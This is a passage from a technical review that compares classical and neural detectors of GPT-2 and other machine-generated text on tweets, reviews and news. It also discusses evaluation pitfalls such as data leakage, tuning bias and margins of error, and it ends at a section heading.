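| LightGBM, BERT features | 85.6% | 67.4% | 16.4% |
| XGBoost, BERT features | 85.2% | 65.6% | 16.7% |
| Character network | 84.1% | 77.6% | 23.2% |
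| Logistic regression, BERT features | 83.9% | 63.8% | 17.4% |

The SVM correctly identified 266 of 384 GPT-2 tweets, LightGBM 259, XGBoost 252 and logistic regression 245. Only seven tweets separate each classifier from the next, so the order of any adjacent pair means little. The SVM also mislabelled the fewest human tweets as generated, which makes its first place more convincing. The two boosting methods, LightGBM and XGBoost, did not beat it even with dense features, which suit tree-based models.

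Fagni and colleagues found that a character-based recurrent network was the best at catching GPT-2 tweets, and suggested that such networks may have an advantage on short texts. A simpler explanation is that the network flagged more tweets overall, which would make it catch more of every bot's tweets. It flagged 26% of human tweets, compared with 9% for RoBERTa in the same draft. The character network in the reanalysis shows the same pattern, catching 78% of GPT-2 tweets but flagging 23% of human ones. On an equal mix of the two, it would be right about 77% of the time, compared with 81% or 82% for RoBERTa.

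These GPT-2 results also depend heavily on one bot account, which posted 1,792 of the 3,711 GPT-2 tweets. A classifier that learned the habits of that bot, or of the person it imitated, would appear to detect GPT-2 well.

### Measures of style instead of word counts

Fröhling and Zubiaga started from known weaknesses of generated text and designed features to measure them. They grouped the weaknesses under four headings:

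- Lack of variety. The features include the shares of different word classes, the number of named people and places, and the ways a text refers back to them.
- Repetition. The features include the share of very common words and the overlap in words and word classes between one sentence and the next.
- Lack of coherence. One feature group tracks each person or thing through the text and records whether it is the subject, the object, in another role or absent in each sentence. With four possible states there are 16 possible transitions between neighbouring sentences, and the features are the share of each.
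- Lack of purpose. The features measure how strongly a text's vocabulary fits topics such as emotion or opinion, on the assumption that people concentrate on fewer topics.

They added readability scores, punctuation and counts of characters, syllables, words and sentences. The detector is borderline classical because finding word classes and references requires language-processing tools that contain small trained networks, but it still needs far less computation than BERT.

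#### Four algorithms on the same features

In trials on OpenAI's GPT-2 dataset, Fröhling and Zubiaga compared three classical algorithms and a small neural network that they trained from scratch.

| Algorithm | 124M, pure | 1.5B, pure | 124M, top-k | 1.5B, top-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 88.5% | 76.0% | 92.3% | 84.7% |
| SVM | 84.7% | 70.4% | 90.0% | 82.1% |
| Logistic regression | 82.2% | 70.7% | 81.1% | 75.0% |
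| Random forest | 81.4% | 69.4% | 85.2% | 77.4% |

The neural network scored highest on all four collections, so it was used in the rest of the work. Among the other three classifiers, the SVM scored highest on three collections and nearly tied with logistic regression on the fourth. The random forest scored lowest on pure samples but beat logistic regression on top-k samples by 4 points for the 124M model and 2 points for the 1.5B model.

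The random forest's advantage over logistic regression holds at the threshold it used, but not across thresholds in general. On top-k samples from the 124M model, the forest had an AUC of 0.888 and logistic regression 0.890, so they ranked texts about equally well. On the 1.5B model's top-k samples, the forest had an AUC of 0.819 and logistic regression 0.823.

The SVM beat logistic regression by 7 to 9 points on top-k samples, a surprisingly large gap given how similar the two methods are in their linear form. The SVM may have used a curved boundary, and the neural network's success suggests that combinations of style features carry information that a weighted sum can't use. Alternatively, logistic regression may not have reached its best weights. Fröhling and Zubiaga stopped training after at most 250 iterations, and logistic regression can converge slowly when some features, like word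 totals, run into the hundreds while others are shares between 0 and 1.

#### Which features did the work

They also trained a separate classifier on each group of features. Selected accuracies show that pure and top-k samples have different weaknesses.

| Features | 124M, pure | 124M, top-k | 1.5B, pure | 1.5B, top-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total characters, syllables, words, sentences | 82.2% | 81.7% | 71.6% | 74.7% |
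| Variety of vocabulary | 79.2% | 82.1% | 67.8% | 75.6% |
| Named people, places and so on | 79.5% | 72.5% | 67.7% | 66.0% |
| References back to them | 74.7% | 61.8% | 63.7% | 59.5% |
| All features | 89.7% | 92.7% | 75.9% | 85.8% |

Features that track names and references through a text work better on pure samples, while vocabulary variety works better on top-k samples. This fits the earlier finding that top-k sampling is detectable mainly through word frequencies.

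The top row suggests a problem with the dataset. A classifier given only four totals, and no words, reached 82% accuracy on text from the 124M model. Part of that accuracy comes from averages such as word length, because a classifier that saw only relative measures reached 79%. But the human and machine documents probably also differ in length, and a detector can exploit that without learning anything about how GPT-2 writes.

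### Combining style and word counts

Fröhling and Zubiaga found that style features did better than their TF-IDF baseline on pure samples but worse on top-k samples. They therefore combined the two by stacking, and tried logistic regression and a neural network as the meta-learner, the classifier that makes the final decision. They tested this on GPT-2, GPT-3 (OpenAI's much larger 2020 model) and GROVER.

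| Generator | Style features | TF-IDF | Stacked, logistic regression | Stacked, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M, pure | 89.7% | 85.5% | 87.7% | 91.8% |
| GPT-2 1.5B, pure | 75.9% | 71.0% | 74.0% | 78.2% |
| GPT-2 124M, top-k | 92.7% | 95.9% | 96.6% | 97.1% |
| GPT-2 1.5B, top-k | 85.8% | 91.5% | 92.0% | 92.4% |
| GPT-3 | 77.9% | 74.9% | 76.1% | 78.6% |
| GROVER | 69.2% | 69.0% | 68.9% | 72.4% |

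Stacking with a neural network as the meta-learner beat the better of the two detectors on all six collections. The gains ranged from 0.7 points on GPT-3 to 3.2 on GROVER, with about 2 points on pure GPT-2 samples and 1 point on top-k samples. The GPT-3 test set has only 402 texts, so the gain there amounts to about three texts.

Stacking with a logistic regression meta-learner did worse on pure samples than style features alone. A likely reason is that the meta-learner gave the TF-IDF classifier too much weight. Fröhling and Zubiaga report that their ensembles were almost perfect on the training data, which suggests that the meta-learner was trained on the same texts as the detectors it combined.

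Adding more classifiers to the ensemble didn't help. A larger ensemble combined a separate classifier for each feature group with the TF-IDF baseline. It scored 71.6% on pure samples from the 1.5B model when a neural network combined their outputs, about 4 points below the single classifier that used all the style features together.

Fröhling and Zubiaga call their best ensemble at least competitive with BERT because it scored 78.2% on pure samples from the 1.5B model, close to the 79% that Ippolito and colleagues reported for BERT on the 774M model. The comparison favors the ensemble, because most of its texts were whole documents while BERT classified texts of 192 tokens, and detectors are much more accurate on longer texts.

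### Tests across generators

Most comparisons of algorithms use training and test text from the same source. Fröhling and Zubiaga also tested each style-based detector on text from every other source. Some of their GPT-2 figures appeared earlier, and the full set shows how well the detectors worked on text from other models.

| Trained on | 124M, pure | 1.5B, pure | 124M, top-k | 1.5B, top-k | GPT-3 | GROVER |
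|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M, pure | 89.7% | 72.8% | 48.7% | 47.1% | 47.5% | 47.9% |
| 1.5B, pure | 74.0% | 75.9% | 50.4% | 48.9% | 46.8% | 51.6% |
| 124M, top-k | 33.8% | 44.5% | 92.7% | 80.8% | 53.7% | 50.2% |
| 1.5B, top-k | 29.2% | 38.2% | 90.8% | 85.8% | 53.5% | 50.3% |
| GPT-3 | 43.6% | 45.2% | 73.6% | 65.8% | 77.9% | 58.9% |
| GROVER | 33.3% | 43.9% | 66.2% | 64.3% | 53.7% | 69.2% |

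None of the detectors trained on GPT-2 text was of practical use on text from GPT-3 or GROVER. Detectors trained on GPT-3 and GROVER did fairly well on GPT-2's top-k samples but worse than guessing on its pure samples. GPT-3 and GROVER both used nucleus sampling, with p set to 0.85 and 0.94 respectively. Detectors seem to transfer more easily between different models that use truncated sampling than between two sampling methods on the same model.

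The detector trained on top-k samples from the 124M model was only 53.7% accurate on GPT-3, but its threshold was in the wrong place. Its AUC was 0.769, which means it usually ranked GPT-3's texts above human ones. By the bell-curve formula, a better threshold would give an accuracy of about 70%, and finding it would take only a modest number of labelled GPT-3 texts. The detector trained on the 1.5B model's top-k samples had an AUC of only 0.545 on GPT-3, so a new threshold wouldn't make it accurate.

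Training on a mixture of all the sources gave 75.5% accuracy on a mixed test set, but only 51.0% on GPT-3. Most of the gap came from a single feature group, which scored each text by how well its pairs of content words matched pairs in the training texts. Without that group, accuracy rose to 71.4% on GPT-3 and 77.0% on the mixed test set. Like word counts, these features depend on the training vocabulary, while most of the others can be calculated from the text alone. That is a reason to expect word-count detectors to transfer badly too, but Fröhling and Zubiaga didn't test the TF-IDF baseline across generators.

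### GPT-2 product reviews

Later researchers have also used a dataset of Amazon reviews for comparisons. In *Creating and detecting fake reviews of online products* (2022), Kandpal, Jung and colleagues tried the language models ULMFiT and GPT-2 as generators of fake reviews and kept GPT-2 because it was better. The dataset, usually named after another team member, Joni Salminen, contains 20,216 generated reviews and 20,216 human ones.

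According to Kandpal and colleagues, a machine classifier could separate the two classes almost perfectly, while human raters were much less accurate and agreed less with one another. Kandpal and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa on these reviews to make their own detector, fakeRoBERTa. Tukmacheva, Oseledets and Frolov (2023) used it as a benchmark in *Mitigating Human and Computer Opinion Fraud via Contrastive Learning* and give its accuracy as 96%. The size of the dataset helped. It has 40,432 reviews, and Jawahar and colleagues found that RoBERTa needed several thousand examples to become accurate on GPT-2's Amazon reviews.

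The most elaborate classical attempt on these reviews is *An Optimized Machine Learning Classifier for Detecting Fake Reviews Using Extracted Features*, by Anshuman, Balaji and colleagues (2025). They started with 13,539 features, mostly TF-IDF values for runs of one to four words, plus raw word counts, character n-grams and about 40 measures such as punctuation density and sentiment. A search procedure cut these to 1,368. They then stacked a random forest, an SVM, XGBoost and extra trees (a variant of the random forest that splits more randomly), using logistic regression to combine their outputs into a final prediction. The stack scored 95.4%.

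The test was easier than fakeRoBERTa's, so the similar scores don't show that the stack is as accurate. Before splitting the data, Anshuman and colleagues applied a procedure meant for classes of unequal size. It adds artificial examples to the smaller class, which should have had no effect here because the classes were equal, and deletes texts whose nearest neighbours mostly belong to the opposite class. This cut the 40,432 reviews to 21,905, presumably removing the most ambiguous ones. The test reviews came from this reduced set, so the stack was not tested on many of the hard cases. The procedure also left the classes unbalanced. Only 37% of the test reviews were machine-generated, so labelling every review "human" would have scored 63%.

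Even allowing for this, classifiers seem to do far better on these reviews than on the GPT-2 reviews in earlier experiments, where OpenAI's word-count baseline scored 70% and another TF-IDF classifier 54%. Length may be part of the reason. *A Multi-Embedding Convergence Network on Siamese Architecture for Fake Reviews*, a 2024 paper on the same data, notes that the fake reviews are shorter than the real ones. Raw word counts reveal length, so a classifier that includes them can use this difference. The earlier experiments also differed in their generators and in how closely the training texts matched the test texts, so length is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

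Reviews from newer generators aren't necessarily harder to detect. The master's thesis *Detection of AI-Generated Fake Reviews* (Bade, 2026) tested four neural detectors, but no classical classifiers, on the GPT-2 reviews and on reviews from three recent models, including a LLaMA and a Qwen model. The newer reviews were easier to detect, and two of the detectors scored 99% to 100% on them. However, the two sets cover different products and use different human reviews, so this isn't a controlled comparison of the generators.

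*Detecting AI-Generated Reviews for Corporate Reputation Management* (2025) compared four types of classifier on newer, ChatGPT-generated reviews, using four groups of predictive features. A random forest did best, scoring 98.5%.

### Naming the author instead of spotting the machine

In *TURINGBENCH* (2021), Uchendu, Ma and colleagues tested how well a random forest and an SVM could name the author of a news article, which is a different task from detecting machine-generated text. There were 20 possible "authors", one human and 19 text generators, so guessing would score 5%. Five of the generators were versions of GPT-2. The researchers gave each generator the headlines of 10,000 human-written articles, mostly about politics. This produced a dataset of about 200,000 articles, including the originals, of which 168,612 remained after cleaning.

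| Classifier | Accuracy at naming one of 20 authors |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 81.7% |
| BERT | 80.8% |
| SVM on 3-grams | 73.0% |
| Random forest on TF-IDF | 61.5% |
| Random forest on style features | 49.4% |

An accuracy of 61.5% is 12 times the guessing rate for this task, though it would be poor for telling human from machine. It can't be converted into a detection score, because confusing the 124M and 355M versions of GPT-2 counts as an error here, even though both answers correctly identify the text as machine-written.

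With more than 30,000 test articles, the SVM's 11.5-point lead is far too large to be chance. But the two classifiers also used different features, so the gap doesn't measure the difference between the algorithms alone. Some authors were also easy to recognise from length and layout. Human articles averaged 233 words and those from the four standard GPT-2 models about 120, while those from another model, XLM, averaged 388 words in about four sentences.

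Uchendu and colleagues ran a separate human-or-machine task for each generator but included no classical classifiers. BERT's F1 on the four standard GPT-2 sizes was between 0.65 and 0.79 after they halved the test articles to make the task harder.

### The rankings side by side

The table below lists the comparisons within each study, from best to worst. It leaves out neural networks.

| Study | Text | Features | Ranking |
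|---|---|---|---|
| Fagni and colleagues | Tweets, 29% of bot tweets by GPT-2 | TF-IDF | SVM 81.1%, logistic regression 80.4%, random forest 77.2% |
| Fagni and colleagues | Same tweets | BERT | SVM 84.2%, logistic regression 83.5%, random forest 82.7% |
| Frej and colleagues | Same tweets | BERT | SVM 87.6%, LightGBM 85.6%, XGBoost 85.2%, logistic regression 83.9% |
| Fröhling and Zubiaga | GPT-2 124M, pure | Style | SVM 84.7%, logistic regression 82.2%, random forest 81.4% |
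| Fröhling and Zubiaga | GPT-2 1.5B, pure | Style | Logistic regression 70.7%, SVM 70.4%, random forest 69.4% |
| Fröhling and Zubiaga | GPT-2 124M, top-k | Style | SVM 90.0%, random forest 85.2%, logistic regression 81.1% |
| Fröhling and Zubiaga | GPT-2 1.5B, top-k | Style | SVM 82.1%, random forest 77.4%, logistic regression 75.0% |
| Uchendu and colleagues | News, naming one of 20 authors | 3-grams or TF-IDF | SVM 73.0%, random forest 61.5% |

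The SVM ranks first in every row of the table but one, where it trails by 0.3 points. This is the most consistent pattern, though three of the rows use the same tweets and four come from one study. The order of logistic regression and the random forest varies more. The forest is ahead only on style features and top-k samples, and there the AUCs are equal.

The evidence on word counts is weaker than the table suggests, because only the top row compares these algorithms on the same word counts in a human-or-machine task, and most of that row's machine texts aren't by GPT-2. The random forest's weakness on word counts is still plausible, since it is consistent with how trees split sparse data and with the forest's improvement on BERT features. The SVM's advantage over logistic regression on word counts is less than a point and may not be real.

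The choice of algorithm matters less than the text being classified. Fröhling and Zubiaga's TF-IDF baseline ranged from 71.0% to 95.9% across four GPT-2 collections, a 25-point spread with the same algorithm. The three algorithms differed by 4 points when classifying the tweets by word counts, and by at most 9 points on any one collection when using style features.

### Too little evidence on naive Bayes and ensembles

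None of these studies reports a score for naive Bayes on GPT-2 text. The nearest evidence is Liyanage and Buscaldi's test on newer generators, in which naive Bayes came within 3 points of the best ensemble, but many of the labels in that test could be guessed from the texts' topics. There's little reason to expect naive Bayes to beat logistic regression with half a million training texts, but its simpler estimates might make it competitive on a few thousand tweets or reviews.

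Ensembles have been tested more, but few tests isolate the benefit of combining classifiers. The best evidence in their favour is Fröhling and Zubiaga's stack, which combined two quite different representations of a text. An older experiment on fake Amazon and Yelp reviews, whose results *DeepTrust* (2022) reproduces, combined neural and statistical detectors. It measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of machine texts missed equals the share of human texts wrongly flagged. OpenAI's RoBERTa detector alone had a rate of 23.5%. Adding GLTR lowered it to 22.5%, and adding GROVER's detector did not change it further. With only 240 reviews, a one-point difference means very little. The combination also did worse than RoBERTa alone on the Amazon reviews (25.0% against 20.9%) and better on the Yelp reviews (19.6% against 25.8%).

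A fair test of voting would give naive Bayes, logistic regression and an SVM the same word counts from GPT-2 text and compare their vote with the best of the three on unfiltered texts. The gain might be too small to justify the extra work, but OpenAI's public dataset is large enough to detect even a one-point gain.

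## Cross-validation, data leakage and the reading of accuracy scores

Many of the accuracy gaps between algorithms on GPT-2 text are only a percentage point or two, and a flaw in an experiment can easily produce a gap of that size. A classifier's score depends on how the experimenters split the texts and chose the settings, and on how many texts they tested. Even a sound score can mislead, because most test sets are about half machine text, unlike most real collections.

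### A sound protocol, step by step

Suppose a researcher has 5,000 labelled texts and wants to know how well logistic regression on TF-IDF features works.

1. Remove duplicates, and put texts that belong together (the same prompt, account or source page) into groups.
2. Set aside whole groups, about 1,000 texts in all, as the test set.
3. Divide the other 4,000 texts into five folds, again keeping groups whole. For each setting of C, train on four folds and score the fifth, in rotation. Each time, build the vocabulary and the idf weights from the four training folds only.
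4. Choose the setting with the best average score, and refit the vocabulary, the idf weights and the classifier on all 4,000 texts.
5. Run the result on the test set once, and report the score with its margin of error.

Step 3 is the easiest to get wrong, because it is convenient to compute TF-IDF values for the whole collection before splitting it. *RobustModelMaker* (2026), a paper on a tool for scientific machine learning, explains that preprocessing or tuning on the entire dataset lets the held-out fold influence the model and biases the score upward.

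How much this matters depends on whether the preprocessing uses the labels. Calculating idf weights doesn't use them. If a word occurs in one of 400 training texts and one of 100 held-out texts, its idf is 6.30 based on the training texts alone and 6.12 based on all 500, a difference that will hardly change any prediction.

Selecting words by how well they separate the classes is much more dangerous. Suppose there are 50 human texts, 50 machine texts and 10,000 words, each of which occurs in five texts chosen at random. About 280 words will occur only in machine texts and about 280 only in human ones. If the researcher keeps just these words and then runs cross-validation, every held-out text will contain about 28 words from its own class's list and none from the other. The accuracy will be close to 100%, although it would be 50% on new texts because the words are unrelated to authorship.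 Anshuman and colleagues made the same type of error when they deleted ambiguous reviews before splitting their data, since the deletion used the labels of reviews that later became test cases.

### Fixed validation sets, k-fold and nested cross-validation

Methods for choosing settings differ mainly in how much computation they need. Amangeldi, Alikhanov and colleagues (2026), in *AI Generated Text Detection*, tuned a TF-IDF logistic regression over three vocabulary sizes, three values of C and two types of penalty, for a total of 18 combinations. The table shows how many training runs such a search needs, excluding the final refits. The dataset sizes are rough guides.

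| Protocol | Training runs | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed validation set, plus a test set | 18 | Tens of thousands of texts or more |
| Five-fold cross-validation, plus a test set | 90 | A few thousand texts |
| Nested cross-validation, five outer and five inner folds | 450 | A few hundred texts, with none to spare for a test set |

Nested cross-validation repeats the whole search for settings inside each training set. The researcher holds out one outer fold, runs a five-fold search on the remaining texts, trains a classifier on them with the best setting and tests it once on the outer fold. After five rounds, every text has been used to test a classifier whose settings were chosen without it.

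The five rounds may each choose a different value of C. As *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) points out, the average score therefore measures the procedure of searching for C and then training, rather than a particular SVM or logistic regression. To get a classifier for actual use, the researcher runs the search once more on all the texts.

Nested cross-validation would waste computing time on a dataset as large as OpenAI's. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recommends it for small datasets where a separate test set isn't feasible.

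Ordinary "flat" cross-validation uses the same folds to tune classifiers and to compare them. *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (2018) argues that the extra computation of nested cross-validation is rarely worthwhile for someone who only wants to pick a good classifier. If every candidate's score is too high by a similar amount, the best one still tends to score highest. But anyone who wants to publish the chosen classifier's accuracy needs to measure it on texts that were not used to choose it.

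### How much tuning inflates a score

The highest of several noisy scores is usually too high, because it tends to belong to a good candidate whose score was also raised by chance. Economists call this the winner's curse, and *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026) gives it as the reason for using five outer and five inner folds.

The size of the effect is easy to estimate. Suppose ten settings all have a true accuracy of 80% and their errors are independent. The best of the ten will then beat 80% by this much on average:

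| Validation texts | Standard error of each score | Average excess of the best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.8 points | 4.4 points |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 1.9 points |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 0.6 points |

In practice the excess is smaller, because classifiers with neighbouring values of C make mostly the same errors.

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, measured overfitting of a model's settings, as opposed to its weights, with kernel ridge regression, a close relative of the kernel SVM. They began with an artificial problem for which they could generate unlimited test data. They drew 1,000 training sets of 64 examples each and let an optimiser adjust the settings to lower the cross-validation error. That error kept falling throughout, but the true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then rose,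 because the optimiser had started fitting the settings to chance features of the 64 examples.

They then ran 10-fold cross-validation on 13 small benchmark datasets in two ways, choosing the settings either once on all the data or separately within each fold. Choosing them on all the data made the error rate look lower on every dataset, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points. The largest difference was on a breast cancer dataset with 277 cases, where the error rate was 26.3% instead of 27.5%.

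A bias of one percentage point can be larger than the gaps between algorithms. On a heart disease dataset, Cawley and Talbot's three algorithms were within 0.14 points of one another when each was tuned properly. A common shortcut, which tunes on the first five splits and reuses the median settings for all the others, lowered the measured error of kernel ridge regression by 1.01 points. On five of the 13 datasets, the shortcut helped kernel ridge regression significantly more than it helped a competing method. It could therefore reverse a ranking as well as inflate the scores.

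None of the 13 datasets was text, and the largest training set had 1,300 examples. The results are a reason to be cautious about studies that tune many settings on a few hundred texts, but not to doubt OpenAI's baseline scores, which came from far larger sets.

### What cross-validation estimates

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of models trained on many different datasets of the same kind. The estimate gives little indication of whether one particular dataset produced a better or worse model than usual. Their simulations suggest that this holds more widely. If so, a cross-validation score of 85% estimates the average accuracy of classifiers trained on similar datasets, not the accuracy of the one the researcher trained.

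The average accuracy is the right measure for comparing algorithms. Anyone about to use a particular detector needs to know how accurate that detector is, which can be measured directly by running the finished detector on new texts.

Bates and colleagues also found that the usual margins of error for cross-validation are too narrow. The standard formula treats the errors on different texts as independent, but they are correlated because each text is used for both training and testing. In their example, a logistic regression with 90 cases and 1,000 features, of which only four mattered, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach the intended rate. Word counts for a small set of tweets also have many more columns than rows, so margins of error for classifiers trained on them may also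 be too narrow.

Their remedy uses repeated inner splits to measure how much the error estimate varies, so that the confidence intervals are valid. It is also called "nested cross-validation", but it differs from the version described above, which keeps tuning separate from testing.

### Leaks in human-or-machine datasets

Careful tuning does not help if the test texts have too much in common with the training texts, which is a form of data leakage. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) collected reviews that had found leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 329 papers. They then re-examined civil war prediction, where several papers had reported that complex models were much better than logistic regression. Once they removed the leakage, none of the complex models performed substantively better than decades-old logistic regression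 models.

Readers could not have found these errors from the papers alone, so Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers publish an information sheet with each model explaining why its test data are free of leakage. Few studies of GPT-2 detection give that much detail, so readers can only assume that leakage did not affect most of their scores.

#### Near-duplicate texts

If a text appears in both the training and test sets, a classifier can recognise its rare words without learning anything about GPT-2. Web pages are prone to such duplication because they share cookie notices, menus and error messages, all of which Fröhling and Zubiaga found in OpenAI's dataset.

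Removing exact copies isn't enough. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) describes a stricter rule that deletes any training text sharing a run of 30 tokens with a test text. This leaves the test set unchanged, so scores on it stay comparable with earlier ones. Many tweets are shorter than 30 tokens, so a shorter run, or a limit on the share of words in common, would suit them better.

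#### One prompt on both sides of a split

The news dataset TuringBench is a good example of a careful split. It has up to 20 articles per headline, all about the same event. Uchendu and colleagues divided the data 70:10:20 into training, validation and test sets and kept all articles from one headline in the same set. With a random split, each test article would have covered the same event as about 13 training articles.

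This sort of leak doesn't always raise the score. In the tasks that pair human articles with those of a single generator, each headline has one article of each class. If a journalist's article were in the test set and the machine-written article for the same headline were in the training set, the classifier would wrongly treat the names they share as evidence for "machine". A random split might therefore make the classifier look worse than it is. Either way, the score would no longer measure how well it handles new stories.

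#### One bot account on both sides of a split

Fagni and colleagues' published counts for TweepFake show that they did not keep each account's tweets on one side of the split. The test set contains 484 tweets from bots in a group they call "others". The bots that clearly belong to this group posted 946, 1,289, 1,030, 52 and 1,523 tweets. No combination of these numbers adds up to 484, even if we include another bot that may belong to the group and posted 128 tweets. At least one account must therefore have tweets on both sides of the split.

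Probably nearly all of them are. The test set contains 10.3% of the GPT-2 tweets, 10.0% of the recurrent-network tweets and 9.7% of the rest, as expected if the researchers drew a tenth of all tweets at random.

A word-count classifier could therefore learn the phrases a bot often uses during training and recognise them in the test. The SVM's reported 81.1% measures how well it detects new tweets from bots whose tweets were also in its training data, and its accuracy on an unfamiliar bot is likely to be lower. The neural detectors had the same advantage, so it distorts the comparison between methods less than the scores themselves, though a method that memorises more easily would gain more.

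A better split would keep each bot in the same fold as the person it imitates. If the person's tweets were in the training set and the bot's in the test set, the classifier would learn that person's favourite topics as signs of human writing, and the test would be unfairly hard. The 23 bots and 17 people would form 16 groups, since several bots share a target and one bot imitates two people. Five folds are possible, but they would be uneven because one group contains 19% of the tweets.

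Nested cross-validation would not solve the problem, because it cannot repair an outer split that leaks groups (*Model validation in machine learning*).

#### Topics that differ between the classes

Amangeldi and colleagues encountered this leak when they combined two collections of human and AI text, one of questions and answers and one of student essays, covering 20 topics. After a random split, even logistic regression scored suspiciously well, and they concluded that it had learned the topics' vocabulary. They then split the data by topic, using five topics for training, eight for validation and seven for testing. Logistic regression scored 99.2% on the training texts but 82.9% on the new topics. This 16-point gap measures overfitting rather than the effect of the leak, which can't be calculated because they did not publish the score from the random split.

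The inner folds also need to be grouped by topic. Amangeldi and colleagues chose C and the vocabulary size by five-fold cross-validation, but they don't mention keeping each topic within a single fold. If they used ordinary random folds, the search would have favoured settings that help the classifier memorise topics, which are the wrong settings for a test on new topics.

If one class has topics that the other lacks, splitting by topic cannot help, so the researcher has to match the topics of the two classes when collecting the texts. The usual method is to generate each machine text from the headline or question of a human one. This is unnecessary for OpenAI's dataset, because the topics of its two classes already match closely.

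#### Length

Human articles in TuringBench are about twice as long as those from the standard GPT-2 models, so a classifier can use length as a clue. Uchendu and colleagues halved the test articles but left the training articles whole. A halved human article has about 116 words, almost exactly the length of a complete GPT-2 article in the training set. A detector that had learned to label longer articles as human would therefore classify nearly every test article as machine-generated. Their detection scores may partly reflect errors caused by article length.

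Cutting all texts to the same number of words, across both classes and both the training and test sets, prevents a classifier from using length as a clue. Ippolito and colleagues did this with their 192-token passages. Length normalisation removes only part of the clue, because a longer text still contains more different words.

#### Formatting marks

Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, examined ten sets of scientific documents from six public resources. They trained a logistic regression on 27 superficial features. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, ranged from 0.833 to 0.997. On three sets of papers from a preprint server, it outscored every actual detector they tried. The strongest clue was line breaks, because the human texts came from PDF files and kept the line breaks of the printed page, while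 each machine text was a single block.

One test of whether detectors relied on line breaks was to re-wrap the lines of machine-written abstracts without changing a word. This reversed 20% to 27% of one public detector's correct decisions.

Formatting can also reveal which texts are machine-written. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025) reports that in one large dataset, every machine-written recipe had numbered steps and no human-written recipe did. One score fell from 92.67 to 89.67 after the organisers cleaned the data.

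A standard bag of words is less exposed to this than most methods, because the default tokeniser discards line breaks, punctuation and single digits, but it can still be affected. If a PDF hyphenates "detection" at the end of a line, the tokeniser may produce "detec" and "tion", and these fragments would then occur only in human texts. Character n-grams and punctuation counts are more exposed than a bag of words.

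Researchers can guard against such marks by passing both classes through the same cleaning program, which should join broken words, merge line breaks and strip list numbers and markup. They can also copy Voznyuk and Grabovoy's check by testing a classifier that uses only length and layout. If it scores well above 50% on a balanced set, a high score from any other detector on that set is weak evidence that the detector can recognize generated text.

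#### Choosing a model on the test set

Researchers often test a dozen classifiers on the test set and report the best score. This uses the test set as a validation set, so the best score tends to overstate that classifier's accuracy (the winner's curse). Fagni and colleagues compared 13 methods on about 2,560 tweets. If all 13 had been equally good and made independent errors, the best score would have exceeded the true accuracy by about 1.3 percentage points on average. RoBERTa's lead over the word-count classifiers is far larger than that, but the ranking of methods with similar scores is uncertain.

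Loose reporting has a similar effect. In *Detecting AI-Generated Text Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning Approaches*, Yadagiri, Teja and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on newer AI text and report an accuracy of 0.85 for the best. According to their results section, that figure comes from five-fold cross-validation in the training phase, and accuracy in the testing phase was 84%. The difference is only one percentage point, but many algorithms differ by just as little. It is safest to choose the best classifier on validation data and run only that one on the test set. A study that needs to compare several should name the comparisons in advance and publish all of them.

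### Margins of error

A test set is a sample, so its score would change a little with different texts. For an accuracy p measured on n independent texts, the 95% margin is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

OpenAI's baseline scored 74.31% on pure samples from the 1.5B model. With 10,000 test texts, the margin of error is 0.9 points, so the true accuracy is probably between 73.5% and 75.2%. TweepFake's SVM scored 81.1% on about 2,560 tweets, which gives a margin of error of 1.5 points. Logistic regression scored 80.4% on the same tweets, a difference smaller than that margin.

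However, overlapping margins don't rule out a real difference in accuracy, because both classifiers labelled the same tweets. Most of the chance involved in selecting those tweets affected both scores equally. If the test set happened to contain many easy tweets, both scores rose.

#### The paired test

McNemar's test removes this shared luck by ignoring every tweet that both classifiers got right or both got wrong. Let b be the number of tweets that only the SVM labelled correctly and c the number that only logistic regression did. If the two were equally accurate, b and c would differ only by chance, and the statistic

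(b − c)² / (b + c)

would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. The SVM's lead of 0.7 points means that b − c is about 18. Fagni and colleagues don't report b and c separately, so the result depends on how often the classifiers differed.

| Tweets that only one got right (b + c) | SVM only (b) | Logistic regression only (c) | Statistic | Chance of a gap this large if equally accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
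| 60 | 39 | 21 | 5.4 | 2% |
| 84 | 51 | 33 | 3.9 | 5% |
| 150 | 84 | 66 | 2.2 | 14% |
| 300 | 159 | 141 | 1.1 | 30% |

The SVM's lead would be established only if it and logistic regression had disagreed on about 84 tweets or fewer, which is 3% of the test set. That is possible, because the two classifiers were very similar. Tuning gave the SVM a linear kernel and C = 1, and logistic regression also had C = 1. Until someone publishes the individual predictions, we can't know whether the SVM is better on these tweets.

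Logistic regression's lead over the random forest, by contrast, can be established on this test set without the individual predictions. The forest made about 584 errors and logistic regression about 502, a difference of 82. Even if they had never misclassified the same tweet, b + c would be only 1,086, and the statistic would still be 6.2.

#### When texts are not independent

These formulas assume that the texts are independent, but tweets from the same account resemble one another, as do essays on the same topic. A test set of 13,000 texts on seven topics is closer to seven observations than to 13,000 when it is used to estimate a detector's accuracy on a new topic.

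This effect can be large. Amangeldi and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and it scored about 95% on the eight validation topics but 88.1% on the seven test topics. The score fell by about 7 points between the two sets of topics, even though the formula gives a margin of only about 0.6 points for the test score. Part of the drop may come from choosing the best version of the model on the validation texts. It would be more honest to report the accuracy for each topic or account and how widely it varies.

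### Where machine text is rare

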